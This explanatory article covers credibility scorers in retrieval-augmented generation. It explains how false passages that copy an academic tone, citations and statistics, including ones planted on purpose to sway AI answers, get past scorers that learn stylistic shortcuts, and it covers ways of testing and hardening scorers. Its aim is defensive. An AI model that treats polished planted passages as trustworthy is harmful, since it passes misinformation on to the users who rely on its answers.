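# Passage credibility scoring in retrieval systems: imitated authoritative style and robust training

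## What a passage credibility scorer does

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a document collection or the web, and a language model uses them to answer a question. Ordinary retrievers choose passages by how well they match the question, and a false passage can match well. Some builders therefore add a credibility scorer, a model that reads each fetched passage and gives it a score meant to reflect how likely it is to be free of false information. The system then relies less on passages with low scores. Because these scorers work mainly from the text, they can give high scores to false passages with an academic or journalistic tone, citations and statistics, even if nobody meant to deceive the scorer.

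One unmarked false passage can make a model's answers much less accurate. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions that need facts from several documents. With clean documents, 49.9% of its answers on one question set (HotPotQA) matched the reference answer exactly. Adding one false document per question reduced this to 19.3%, close to the 18.9% it scored with no documents.

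### One question through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. They don't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The retriever turns the question and every stored passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar content near one another. It then returns the five passages closest to the question. Four are sound: a health agency's advice page (A), an extract from a medical textbook (B), a newspaper report (C) and a pharmacist's chatty blog post (D). Passage E is false. It is laid out like a journal abstract and describes an invented trial in which a five-day course of antibiotics halved the length of colds. The mix of four to one follows *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which combined four Wikipedia passages with one false passage written by a language model.

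The retrieval step doesn't penalize E, which is on topic, perhaps more so than the blog post. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) gives the example of a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same subject, whose vectors may be very similar. Many systems add a reranker, a second model that orders the retrieved passages more carefully, but if it also ranks by relevance, it might well rank E first.

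Next the scorer gives each passage a number, say from 0 to 10, and the builder decides how to use it. The system can drop every passage below a cut-off, keep all five and print a credibility label in front of each, or leave the text alone and reduce the model's attention to low-scoring passages, as CrAM does. The model then writes its answer. If E got a 2, any of these should help. If E got an 8, dropping and labelling are probably worse than having no scorer, since the system may discard the pharmacist's post and label the invented trial as credible.

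### Credibility-aware generation

The labelling option has a formal definition, from Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. Write $x$ for the question, $D_x$ for the documents fetched for it and $y$ for the answer. Ordinary RAG joins question and documents and passes them to the language model:

$$y = \mathrm{LM}([x, D_x])$$

In credibility-aware generation each document $d_i$ comes with a credibility level $c_i$:

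$$y = \mathrm{LM}\left(\left[x, \{[c_i, d_i]\}_{i=1}^{|D_x|}\right]\right)$$

For the cold question, the model receives the question and five label-passage pairs, such as (high, A) and, if the scorer rates E correctly, (low, E). Pan and colleagues found that existing models, including ChatGPT, made limited use of such labels, and they fine-tuned models on about 15,000 examples to use them more.

The definition leaves open where $c_i$ comes from, and for anyone building a scorer that is the interesting part. In the training data the levels came from the retriever. It gave each document or sentence a relevance score, and Pan and colleagues cut the scores into high, medium and low. Nobody judged whether the text was true. For their test questions they used a richer rule. It starts from a relevance level $R$ (3 for high, 1 for low), takes off a level for each full validity period that has passed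 between publication and question, and then adopts the source's reliability level $S$ if that is lower:

$$\mathrm{Cred} = \min\bigl(\max(R - \lfloor T/\text{threshold} \rfloor,\, 1),\; S\bigr)$$

Here $T$ is the document's age when the question is asked. The newspaper report C has $R = 3$ and $S = 3$. If it is four months old and news stays current for three months on that question, it loses one level and ends at 2, medium.

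Passage E is relevant and fresh, so its credibility rating depends on $S$. In their test on polluted news, Pan and colleagues set $S$ to low for fake articles they had generated and to high for articles from reputable news sites. This is a fair way to find out what a model does with good labels, but it gives no evidence that a scorer could produce them, and they list credibility assessment as future work. On three question sets, they also replaced the retriever's levels with ideal ones, high for documents that really supported the answer and low for everything else. The exact-match rate of their 7-billion-parameter model rose by 14.4 percentage points on average.

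### What the number might mean

"Credibility" covers several properties, and published systems differ in which one they score. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, found no widely accepted definition and no standard scale. Some of the methods they cover rate content, and others rate its source. Four meanings matter to someone building a RAG system, and the invented trial scores differently under each.

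| Reading of the score | What settles it | Passage E |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | Evidence about antibiotics and colds | Low |
| The publisher is reliable | Who published it, and their record | Depends on the source label |
| The text looks reliable | Tone, citations, layout | High |
| The passage is relevant | Match with the question | High |

Deng and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both treat credibility as truth, meaning the extent to which a text is free of misinformation. Most users would also assume the score means this.

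Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon score the publisher instead. They multiply each document's similarity to the question by a hand-set weight for its type of source, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. With a similarity of 0.9, passage E would score 0.27 under an honest label and 0.86 under a forged "peer-reviewed" one. On 120 health documents and ten queries, the weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 0.48 to 0.72, but the share of planted misleading documents only fell from 0.32 to 0.28, and for two queries it rose. They ran no significance test on such a small set and call the results exploratory. The planted documents also carried low-weight source labels, which made them easier for the method to demote. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes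 a related approach, in which the system estimates one reliability value per source and uses it to weight that source's vote on the answer.

The clearest separation of these properties comes from older work at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. In 2020, assessors in its health misinformation track judged each document separately for usefulness, credibility and correctness. The 2021 track also judged credibility separately, according to *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022). In *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020*, Chaves Lima, Wright and colleagues (2021) built a model for each of the three properties. Their credibility classifier ignored the page's topic and used the school grade needed to read it, the number of style definitions in its code, its PageRank (a measure of how many other pages link to it) and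 its domain ending. These features measure a mixture of how reliable a page looks and how popular its publisher is, and none of them bears on whether, for example, antibiotics work on colds. A separate model judged correctness by comparing each document's stance with the right answer, which the organisers supplied but a system in use would not have.

Chaves Lima and colleagues identify documents that are relevant, credible and incorrect as a serious threat to users. Passage E is one of these, and a single number can't express that combination. Conversely, Srba and colleagues note that content can lack credibility without being false, which roughly describes the pharmacist's blog.

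Some designs combine relevance and accuracy into one score before the model sees it. The prompt that Pan and colleagues used in testing described the credibility score as one that "indicates the relevance and accuracy of the passage", so the model cannot tell which of the two produced a high score. Jiang and colleagues compute relevance and credibility separately, then take a weighted sum. A tester can inspect the two terms, but high relevance can still partly offset a false passage's low credibility.

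### Trained and prompted scorers

A trained scorer is a model fitted to passages labelled true or false, or reliable or unreliable. The Copenhagen classifier, a small example, was trained on web pages rated from 1 to 5 for credibility, with 4 and 5 counted as credible. Newer scorers are often language models with a classification layer on top. A trained scorer can use any feature that differs between the two groups of training passages, including features that have nothing to do with truth.

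A prompted scorer is a general language model that is asked to rate a passage without any training for the task. Deng and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 two worked examples and asked it for a rating from 0 to 10 using its own knowledge. Jiang and colleagues break each document into facts, written as triples of subject, relation and object, and have the model rate each fact based on whether the subject and object exist and whether the relation between them holds.

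Prompted scorers are easy to set up, and they can catch a plain error when the model has learned about the subject. A model that has learned that antibiotics do nothing against viruses can mark passage E down on that basis. But Pan and colleagues regard a model's internal knowledge as an unstable basis for judging credibility, and a model may have little of it on a recent or obscure claim. The scorer then has to rely largely on tone and layout. The choice of model also seems to matter. In a cut-down version of their system, Jiang and colleagues got 34.4% exact matches on HotPotQA with GLM-4-Flash as the scorer and 41.3% with the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They call the differences relatively small, but seven points looks large for a change to one component. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain came from better knowledge or better instruction following.

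### Thresholds, F1 and AUC

Measuring a scorer requires passages already known to be true or false. If we add a sixth passage, F, a false forum post that recommends antibiotics for every cold, to the five above, a scorer might return these numbers.

| Passage | True? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, health agency page | Yes | 9 |
| B, textbook extract | Yes | 8 |
| C, newspaper report | Yes | 7 |
| D, pharmacist's blog | Yes | 4 |
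| E, invented trial | No | 8 |
| F, forum post | No | 2 |

A threshold turns scores into verdicts. With the threshold at 5, the system accepts A, B, C and E. Letting E in is a false accept, and turning D away is a false reject. Precision is the share of accepted passages that are true (3 of 4) and recall is the share of true passages that the system accepts (also 3 of 4). F1 is their harmonic mean:

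$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.75$$

Lowering the threshold to 3 brings D back and raises F1 to 0.89, with a precision of 4/5 and a recall of 1, but the invented trial is still included. Excluding E requires a threshold above 8, which leaves only passage A and an F1 of 0.40.

F1 can be misleading because it depends on which class it is calculated for. With "true" as the class to find, a system that accepts all six passages gets 0.80, more than the scorer at threshold 5, because most of the passages are true. With "false" as the class to find, that system gets 0 and the scorer at threshold 5 gets 0.50. A reported F1 therefore means little without the class it refers to and the number of passages of each class in the test. In the papers on CrAM and ReliableRAG, F1 compares the final answers with reference answers and doesn't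 measure the scorer.

AUC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true passage scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Four true and two false passages make eight pairs. All four true passages score above F. A also scores above E, B ties with it, and C and D score below it. That makes 5.5 out of 8, or 0.69, where guessing would give 0.5. AUC is 1.0 against F, the forum post, but 0.375 against E, the invented trial, which is worse than guessing. This difference is not visible in the overall figure, so a tester who worries about style should compute AUC separately for false passages that look respectable.

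Deng and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.801 with GPT-3.5 as the scorer. They moved the threshold from 0 to 10, recorded the shares of true and false passages that got through at each step, and took the area under the resulting curve, which is equivalent to counting pairs. Jiang and colleagues used the same procedure with GLM-4-Flash and got 0.86 for whole documents and 0.67 for single facts. Some false documents still scored near the top, which they attribute partly to correct statements inside those documents. Such statements would also lower the figure for single facts. Jiang and colleagues regard GLM-4-Flash as a lower bound on what a stronger model could do.

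Those figures deserve some caution because in both studies the true passages came from Wikipedia and the false ones from a language model. In the CrAM experiments, the false passages were short news-style pieces that GPT-3.5 both wrote and scored. They also tended to name the correct answer and deny it, which false passages outside the experiment need not do. A scorer that could only distinguish encyclopedia text from news would do well on such a test, so the 0.801 can't be attributed to skill at detecting falsehood alone.

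### Text can look like anything

The scorer has only the text to work with. Passage E is false because nobody ran the trial, but nothing in the text shows that. An abstract of an invented trial can have the same headings, the same sort of sample size and the same dry tone as an abstract of a real one. A scorer can compare the claim with what it has learned and check the passage for contradictions. The only other evidence it has is presentation. Presentation correlates with truth to some extent, because careful publishers tend to write in a certain way, but people and language models can easily copy it.

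A passage can imitate authoritative style without anyone intending to influence a scorer. Passage E could have come about in at least three ways. A supplier of antibiotics might have presented a sales claim as research so that AI systems answering health questions would trust it. Someone might have asked a chatbot for an article on colds and posted the fluent, orderly result in good faith, with a made-up study in it. Or a journal might have published the trial, not knowing it was invented, and later withdrawn it, while a copy of the abstract posted by someone else stayed online. Only the first case involves deliberate imitation aimed at a scorer. The text may be identical in all three, and a scorer that reads only the text must then give it the same score.

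A tester can estimate how often the scorer accepts falsehoods that are merely well written by labelling a representative sample from a given collection. An acceptance rate from an earlier sample doesn't limit how often a determined imitator will succeed, because an imitator can watch which passages get through and revise the ones that don't. The false passages in the CrAM experiments fall between these two cases. They were generated as news reports arguing for a wrong answer, but they weren't adjusted to raise their scores. An AUC from such passages therefore applies to polished falsehood, and probably overstates how well the scorer would perform if someone were working against it.

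## Choosing the labels and the cues

A trained scorer can use any difference between its true and false training passages, and style is often the most obvious one. Suppose a builder takes true passages about colds from health agencies and textbooks, and false ones from tabloids and a hoax site. Long sentences, few exclamation marks and a reference list then predict the label very well, and they are far easier to learn than pharmacology. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the passage is true is called a shortcut. A scorer that relies on these shortcuts will give a high score to passage E, the invented antibiotics trial, because E shares those features with the true passages.

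The strength of the shortcut depends mostly on where the labels come from.

| Label source | What the label records | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher ratings | The outlet's reputation | House style, site names, favourite topics |
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | Whether this article's claims held up | Partisan tone, subjects that fact-checkers pick |
| Encyclopedia text against generated falsehoods | Who wrote the text | Machine phrasing, genre |
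| Passages with one fact swapped | Whether someone altered the passage | A clash between the new fact and its surroundings |

### Ratings inherited from the publisher

The easiest way to label a large collection is to rate publishers and give every article its publisher's rating. Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, labelled 103,219 documents from 223 websites this way. The non-credible half came from 205 sites that journalists at PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had listed as fake or as impostors, and the credible half came from 18 outlets that did well in a survey of public trust. This approach is common. Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, describe existing detectors as trained on real news from trustworthy sources and fake news from unreliable ones, and LUN, one of the datasets they use, also labels its articles by publisher.

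Przybyła measured the accuracy of four classifiers on random held-out documents, then on documents whose topics, and finally on documents whose publishers, were missing from the training data.

| Classifier | Random documents | New topics | New publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and phrase counts | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.708 |
| BERT, a pretrained language model | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.796 |
| Style features only | 0.927 | 0.917 | 0.810 |
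| Neural network averaging over sentences | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.825 |

BERT was almost perfect on random documents and wrong about one document in five from an unfamiliar site. Przybyła concludes that the general-purpose classifiers had overfitted to the sources in their training data, which a model can recognise from clues such as a site's name in the text. Anyone who splits a publisher-labelled dataset at random will get scores like those in the first column, but their scorer may perform like the third. Fake news sites also come and go quickly. Fewer than a quarter of those on the PolitiFact list were still running two years later.

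The style classifier used sentence length, capital letters, sequences of parts of speech and categories of words, and it worked better on new publishers than word counts did. In one sample article it picked out emotional words such as "idiots" and "outrage", while the word-count model also picked out "Barack Obama" and "Democrats". Style therefore looked like the more trustworthy cue in 2020, and it was more trustworthy for telling those publishers apart. But the labels could not be used to test whether style indicated the credibility of a single article. For example, the impostor site The Times Mexico mixed made-up stories with articles copied from reputable outlets, and every copied article was labelled "non-credible".

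Przybyła acknowledges this limit and adds that the link between style and credibility might not last, since misleading outlets could come to match real newsrooms in quality and style. Language models have since made this very easy to do.

### Verdicts on single articles

Checking each article individually produces quite different labels. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018) used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked, drawn from nine political publishers. Style separated hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, but the F1 for detecting fake news was 0.46. They concluded that detecting fake news by style does not work.

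Przybyła read his own results as a sign that the approach was worth pursuing after all. The two findings probably conflict less than they seem to. Style is a good indicator of what kind of outlet produced an article, so it works well when articles are labelled by outlet and badly when they are labelled by whether their facts are right. The results can only be compared loosely, because one study reports F1 and the other accuracy, and Potthast and colleagues had only 299 fake articles.

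A scorer can also learn shortcuts from fact-checkers' labels. Of those 299 fake articles, 97% were hyperpartisan, so a scorer could find most of them by partisan tone alone and would then mark down honest partisan writing as well. Fact-checkers' choice of what to check also limits the topics their labels cover. Przybyła mentions a collection of 23,921 web pages matched to claims that PolitiFact and GossipCop had checked. The vast majority concern celebrity gossip, so a scorer trained on them learns little that helps it judge passages about antibiotics.

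### Encyclopedia text against generated falsehoods

Builders who need many labeled passages on a particular subject can take true ones from an encyclopedia and have a language model write false ones. The CrAM and ReliableRAG experiments used this mixture for testing. Its drawback as training data is that the language model wrote all the false passages and none of the true ones.

*The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed that authorship is easy to detect but is weak evidence of whether a text is true. Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to identify an author. The paper's detector, built from Grover, a language model trained on news, could spot a single machine-written sentence in a human-written article with high accuracy. The researchers then put machine-written text in both the true and the false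 articles. Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and people marked the answers true or false, discarding the 29% that made no sense. The detector had to distinguish articles with a false answer from articles with a true one. After training on examples of both, it got 71% right.

A second test used *New York Times* articles in which the researchers had reversed statements by adding or deleting words such as "not". With two changes per article, the detector scored 53%, little better than guessing. With ten changes, it scored 65% but still missed more than half of the altered articles. Schuster and colleagues attribute this to language models writing in the same style whether their output is true or false, whereas people write differently when they lie.

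A scorer trained to separate Wikipedia passages from machine-generated falsehoods can reach high accuracy by detecting machine text. It would give a low score to an accurate advice page that an editor had tidied up with a chatbot, and a high score to a hoax that a person wrote. A test set built from the same mixture contains neither case, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Grover is old, but there is little reason to expect newer models to leave clearer traces of falsehood in their style.

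### Passages with one fact swapped

Most of these shortcuts disappear if the false examples are altered copies of true ones. In *Why So Gullible?*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023) took passages retrieved for factual questions and replaced the correct answer with a random name of the same type, for instance Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. The publisher, tone, layout and citations stay the same, so none of them can predict the label. In the textbook extract on colds, a builder might replace "rhinoviruses", the most common cause, with the name of a bacterium.

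Their scorer, which they call a discriminator, is a single layer on top of a question-answering model that reads each passage separately, together with the question. They trained the two jointly by minimising the sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{qa} + L_{bce} + L_{contra}$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises wrong verdicts on individual passages. The third contrasts altered passages with original ones for the same question, so that the more numerous originals don't dominate training.

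When a quarter of the passages were altered, the discriminator detected them with 95.8% precision and 64.8% recall. Hong and colleagues also prompted GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to find the altered passages, and it reached 32.3% precision and 51.0% recall. Flagging passages at random would give about 25% precision, so GPT-3.5 was only slightly better than chance. Adding the discriminator's verdicts to GPT-3.5's prompt raised its exact-match rate from 40.1% to 43.9%, averaged over four levels of alteration. At the highest level, 35%, GPT-3.5 still did worse with the passages and verdicts (28.6%) than with no passages (36.8%), partly because the discriminator had missed some altered passages.

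Swapping names also creates a shortcut, because a random name often clashes with the text around it and a model can learn to notice the clash without learning whether the claim is true. Hong and colleagues concede that swapped text is not very realistic, and they had GPT-4 write a set of contradictory passages, which proved challenging. Passage E is more like these passages, since its author made up the whole trial and its details agree with one another. The discriminator's 95.8% precision on swapped names is therefore little evidence of how it would rate Passage E.

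### How readily detectors take a shortcut

The datasets above differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of a detector's performance is due to style. To control for this, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, took 14 published misinformation datasets and two of their own, in which they had distorted the answers to factual questions. They sorted the items by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model. Then they split each dataset so that the feature's link to the label in training was reversed in the test. For style, the training set might hold mostly subjective falsehoods and neutral truths, and the test set the opposite.

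A detector that ignored style would do about as well on this split as on a random one of the same size. A classifier built on DeBERTa, another pretrained language model, did worse on eight of the sixteen datasets, the same on five and better on three. Its accuracy on one set of Twitter rumours fell from 88.2% to 41.2%, but those percentages could come from a test of only 17 items. Its fall from 97.8% to 14.1% on one of the distorted-answer sets is better evidence, because those percentages require a test of at least about 90 items. This fall also shows that altering facts doesn't remove the style shortcut if the true and false items in the training set still differ in style. A builder who uses altered passages should keep both the original and the altered version of each.

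Wan and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the items in a formal or informal tone, and again tied tone to the label in training and reversed that link in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. A score that far below 50% means the classifier had learned to rely almost entirely on tone. Three detectors designed to resist bias scored between 9.0% and 14.9%. The accuracy of two prompted models hardly changed, presumably because they had no training set to learn the shortcut from, but it was only 53.9% and 58.8% to begin with.

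These figures are close to a worst case. In at least one of the original datasets, true and false items had similar distributions of all four features, so a detector trained on it in the ordinary way would have been less able to use those features as a shortcut. A dataset that contrasts reputable newspapers with hoax sites is probably closer to the rigged split.

### What a citation is worth

A shortcut can be a perfectly good cue for a while. How good depends on how often it occurs in true and in false passages. Write $T$ for a true passage, $F$ for a false one and $C$ for the presence of a citation. Bayes' rule in its odds form is

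$$\frac{P(T \mid C)}{P(F \mid C)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(C \mid T)}{P(C \mid F)}$$

If half of all passages are true, and 80% of true passages and 20% of false ones carry citations, the likelihood ratio for a citation is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A passage with a citation then has odds of 4 to 1 of being true, a probability of 80%. If false passages begin to carry citations more often and nothing else changes, a citation becomes weaker evidence that a passage is true.

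| False passages with a citation | Probability that a passage with a citation is true |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 95% | 46% |

At 80%, a citation makes no difference, and above that it counts slightly against a passage. A scorer trained on data like the first row's doesn't adjust by itself. It still gives a passage 80% with a citation and 20% without one, when both should get 50%, so it wrongly marks down the pharmacist's blog post for lacking a citation.

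Combining several cues helps less when they tend to appear together in false passages. If citations, statistics and neutral tone each have a ratio of 4, a scorer that treats them as independent multiplies the ratios to get odds of 64 to 1, or a 98% probability, that the passage is true. Suppose, however, that a fifth of false passages come from a text generator that always supplies all three cues, and the rest have none. Each cue then occurs in 20% of false passages, and so does the full set. If the cues are independent in true passages, the full set occurs in 0.8³, or 51%, of those. The correct ratio is 0.51/0.2, or about 2.6, which gives a probability of 72%.

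### When writers respond to the score

The share of false passages that include citations is likely to rise if writers gain by adding citations. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could use this to select pupils, but parents who learned of the rule could fill an attic with unread books.

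"Strategic Classification" describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and may change his features, at a cost, before Jury classifies him. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, a difference of 2, so Contestant changes his features only if the cheapest change that gets him accepted costs less than 2.

With $G$ for the gain from acceptance, a writer adds a cue if it costs less than $G$. Let the cost be $c_H$ for an honest writer and $c_D$ for a dishonest one, and suppose both gain equally. The cue separates them only if

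$$c_H < G \le c_D$$

If both writers can add a cue at the same cost, no value of $G$ satisfies this, so the cue cannot separate them, even if it predicted the truth well in older data.

Jury can sometimes overcome this when honest writers start with an advantage. Suppose sound passages have at least five references and unsound ones at most four, adding a reference takes 1 unit of effort, and acceptance is worth 3 units. If the cut-off is five, writers of unsound passages with three or four references will add enough to reach it. If the cut-off is seven, the writer of a sound passage with five references gains by adding two more, but the writer of an unsound passage with four gains nothing by adding three. Honest writers have to pad their pages, but the scorer classifies correctly. If a chatbot reduces the effort per reference to 0.01 units, the cut-off has to rise to 304 references.

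A better approach is to choose a cue that is harder to fake. For example, a citation that the system looks up and checks against the claim is harder to fake than one that only has to be present.

| Cue | Honest writer's cost | Dishonest writer's cost | Who adds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | 1 | 1 | Both |
| The cited source exists and supports the claim | 1 | 50 | The honest writer |

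The cost of 50 stands for getting a false study into a real journal. These numbers are invented, but the ordering should hold for most factual claims, because an honest writer usually has the source already.

The check also makes the cue informative again under Bayes' rule. In the collection where 80% of both true and false passages carry a citation, the presence of a citation doesn't help distinguish them. If the check confirms 90% of the citations in true passages and wrongly confirms 5% of those in false ones, then 72% of true passages and 4% of false ones have a confirmed citation. A confirmed citation is therefore 18 times as likely in a true passage as in a false one, and finding one raises the probability that a passage is true from 50% to about 95%.

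A dishonest writer can still invent a citation and hope that nobody catches it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds this possibility to the game. The total cost of a fake becomes its direct cost plus $p\Delta$, where $p$ is the chance of detection and $\Delta$ is how much worse it is to be caught than accepted. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can misreport assets at a direct cost of 0.2 or earn a credential honestly at a cost of 0.6, and $\Delta$ is 2. The applicant cheats when the detection rate is 5%, because the fake then costs 0.3 in total, but earns the credential when the rate is 40%, because the fake then costs 1.0.

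They write about lending and admissions, but the same calculation applies to citations. With a direct cost of 1 and a gain of 10, faking is no longer worthwhile when $1 + p\Delta \ge 10$. If the writer loses only the acceptance of that one passage, $\Delta$ is 10 and the system must catch 90% of fakes. If the whole site also loses standing worth another 20, $\Delta$ is 30 and catching 30% is enough. A scorer that judges each passage separately and keeps no record of sources can impose only the smaller loss, so a checker that misses one fake in five doesn't deter anyone.

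Checking also produces errors, as when a dead link or paywall makes a genuine citation fail. For this reason, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best amount of checking is the least that deters faking. That seems too little for a RAG system, which also has to deal with false passages written with no thought of a score. Citations can lose their value as a cue even when nobody is trying to game the score, because a chatbot may add references unasked.

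A confirmed citation doesn't prove the claim either. If passage E was a real journal article that has since been withdrawn, a lookup will confirm that it exists and supports the claim, unless the checker also looks for withdrawals. And if any web page counts as a source, a dishonest writer can post a second page and cite it, which lowers the cost from 50 to perhaps 2.

Some builders may prefer to keep the scorer's features secret. Hardt and colleagues regard secrecy as a weak defence, because information leaks out and outsiders can often infer a classifier's rules from its decisions.

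### Citations, quotations and statistics in AI search

Writers already have a reason to add these cues, because AI search engines choose which pages to quote. Two experiments have tested whether the cues help, but both measured how visible a page was in the answer rather than its credibility score.

*GEO* (generative engine optimization; Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer with citations. A language model rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, in one of nine ways. The main measure is the share of the answer's words in sentences that cite the rewritten page, with more weight on earlier sentences. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same edits with GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku on question answering and product recommendation, in six domains. It measured how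 many places earlier the answer cited the page after the edit.

| Edit | Aggarwal and colleagues: share of the answer, % (19.3 unedited) | Puerto and colleagues: places gained, web questions, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | −0.04 |
| Citations added | 24.6 | 0.03 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | −0.53 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | 0.00 |

In the first experiment, adding evidence helped, but an authoritative tone had little effect, which Aggarwal and colleagues call not significant. In the second experiment, only three of 54 combinations of edit and domain produced a significant gain, all in product recommendation, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Moving a page to the top of the model's input list gained it 0.87 places on web questions, far more than any edit.

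Puerto and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the studies' different measures, since a page can take up more of an answer without appearing earlier in it. That is plausible, but they also say that position-adjusted scores generally fell in the earlier study, whereas that study's results table shows them rising for eight of the nine edits. The change of model may also matter, but neither study isolates its effect. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a 2026 survey, rejects the popular claim that such edits raise visibility by 40%, because that figure is the best result on one measure in one setup.

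Evidence from working search engines is mixed too. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), the odds that ChatGPT search retrieved a page were 2.1 times as high if the page contained statistics and 1.3 times as high if it had inline citations. The odds that it cited a retrieved page were about 1.2 times as high in both cases. The comparison was observational, and pages with statistics may be better in other ways. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which covers more than 150,000 answers to commercial questions, found that the engines cite mostly from the top of their own rankings. This fits the importance of list position in C-SEO Bench.

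The disagreement about visibility may not matter much for a scorer. *What Drives AI Citations?* describes a fast-growing industry that advises publishers to add summary boxes, structured data and author information. Publishers who believe the advice will follow it whether or not it works. Puerto and colleagues found that the gain from an edit shrinks as more pages adopt it, so early adopters have a reason to keep looking for new edits. These changes alter the share of true passages and the share of false passages that contain each cue, even if nobody is trying to influence a credibility scorer. A builder who uses such a cue should estimate both shares from a recent labelled sample of the collection, and repeat the estimate as the collection changes.

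## Finding out which features a scorer uses

A labelled sample can show which cues separate true passages from false ones in a collection, but not which of those cues the scorer responds to. The most direct test of that is a paired edit, in which the tester changes one feature of a passage, keeps its claims the same, and scores both versions. A scorer that judged only truth would give both versions the same score.

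### Changing one cue at a time

Suppose a tester wants to know how much a citation adds to a score. She adds a line of further reading that names a real textbook on respiratory infections to each of the six passages about colds. The line doesn't mention antibiotics, so it makes no passage more or less accurate. Any extra line might change the score, so she also makes a control version of each passage, with a line of the same length that names no source, such as an invitation to browse the rest of the site.

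| Passage | Original | With control line | With citation | Citation minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, health agency page | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B, textbook extract | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C, newspaper report | 7 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| D, pharmacist's blog | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| E, invented trial | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| F, forum post | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Write $d_i$ for the last column. The estimated effect of the citation is the average of these differences:

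$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{4}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Comparing the citation version with the original would have given 0.83, because the forum post gained a point from any extra line.

Six passages are too few to give a reliable average. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, here $0.82/\sqrt{6}$ or 0.33, and the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −0.2 to 1.5. If the differences varied as much in a larger sample, the tester would need about 256 passages to estimate the average to within 0.1.

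The pharmacist's blog rose from 4 to 6, so a system with a threshold of 5 would now keep it. That is a good outcome for a bad reason, and the same increase would let in a false passage that started at 4. Passage E's score did not rise, perhaps because it already had references. To find out how those references affect E's score, the tester has to remove them.

A control can change the conclusion of an experiment. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, a message before it rated the credibility of machine-written items on a seven-point scale. Examples of misleading text lowered its average rating of items written to mislead by 0.24 points, but an unrelated message lowered it by 0.19. Without that control, the whole drop would have looked like an effect of the examples. The same thing can happen when researchers edit the items instead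 of adding a message before the rating.

Each cue needs its own edit and its own control.

| Cue | Edit | Control | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | A model rewrites the passage in a neutral or chatty tone | The same model rewrites it and keeps the tone | Hedging, strength of the claim |
| Citations | Remove a real reference, or add a neutral one | Remove or add an equally long line without a source | Technical terms, named experts |
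| Statistics | Put a figure into words ("about half" for 49.6%) | Reword another phrase in the sentence | Precision of the claim |
| Layout | Add headings and bullets to the same words | Move the line breaks | Emphasis |
| Length | Add sentences that repeat earlier points | Paraphrase sentences without adding any | Repetition, match with the question |

The control for tone matters because a model's rewriting leaves traces. If a model wrote only the edited version, a scorer that detects machine text would appear to react to tone. Adding a statistic also adds a claim, so it tests the scorer's response to evidence as well as to style. Rewording an existing statistic avoids most of this problem.

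Someone also has to check that the edit changed only what was intended. In one experiment, Kanaan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite notices and kept a rewrite only if every link, number and contact detail survived and another model confirmed that no content was missing. Two people then reviewed 60 of the rewrites that had passed and agreed that 55 kept the meaning and the request, so automatic checks alone would have left a few bad pairs in the data.

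Single edits miss combinations. Suppose a passage scores 3 as it stands, 4 with a neutral tone, 4 with citations and 7 with both. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for:

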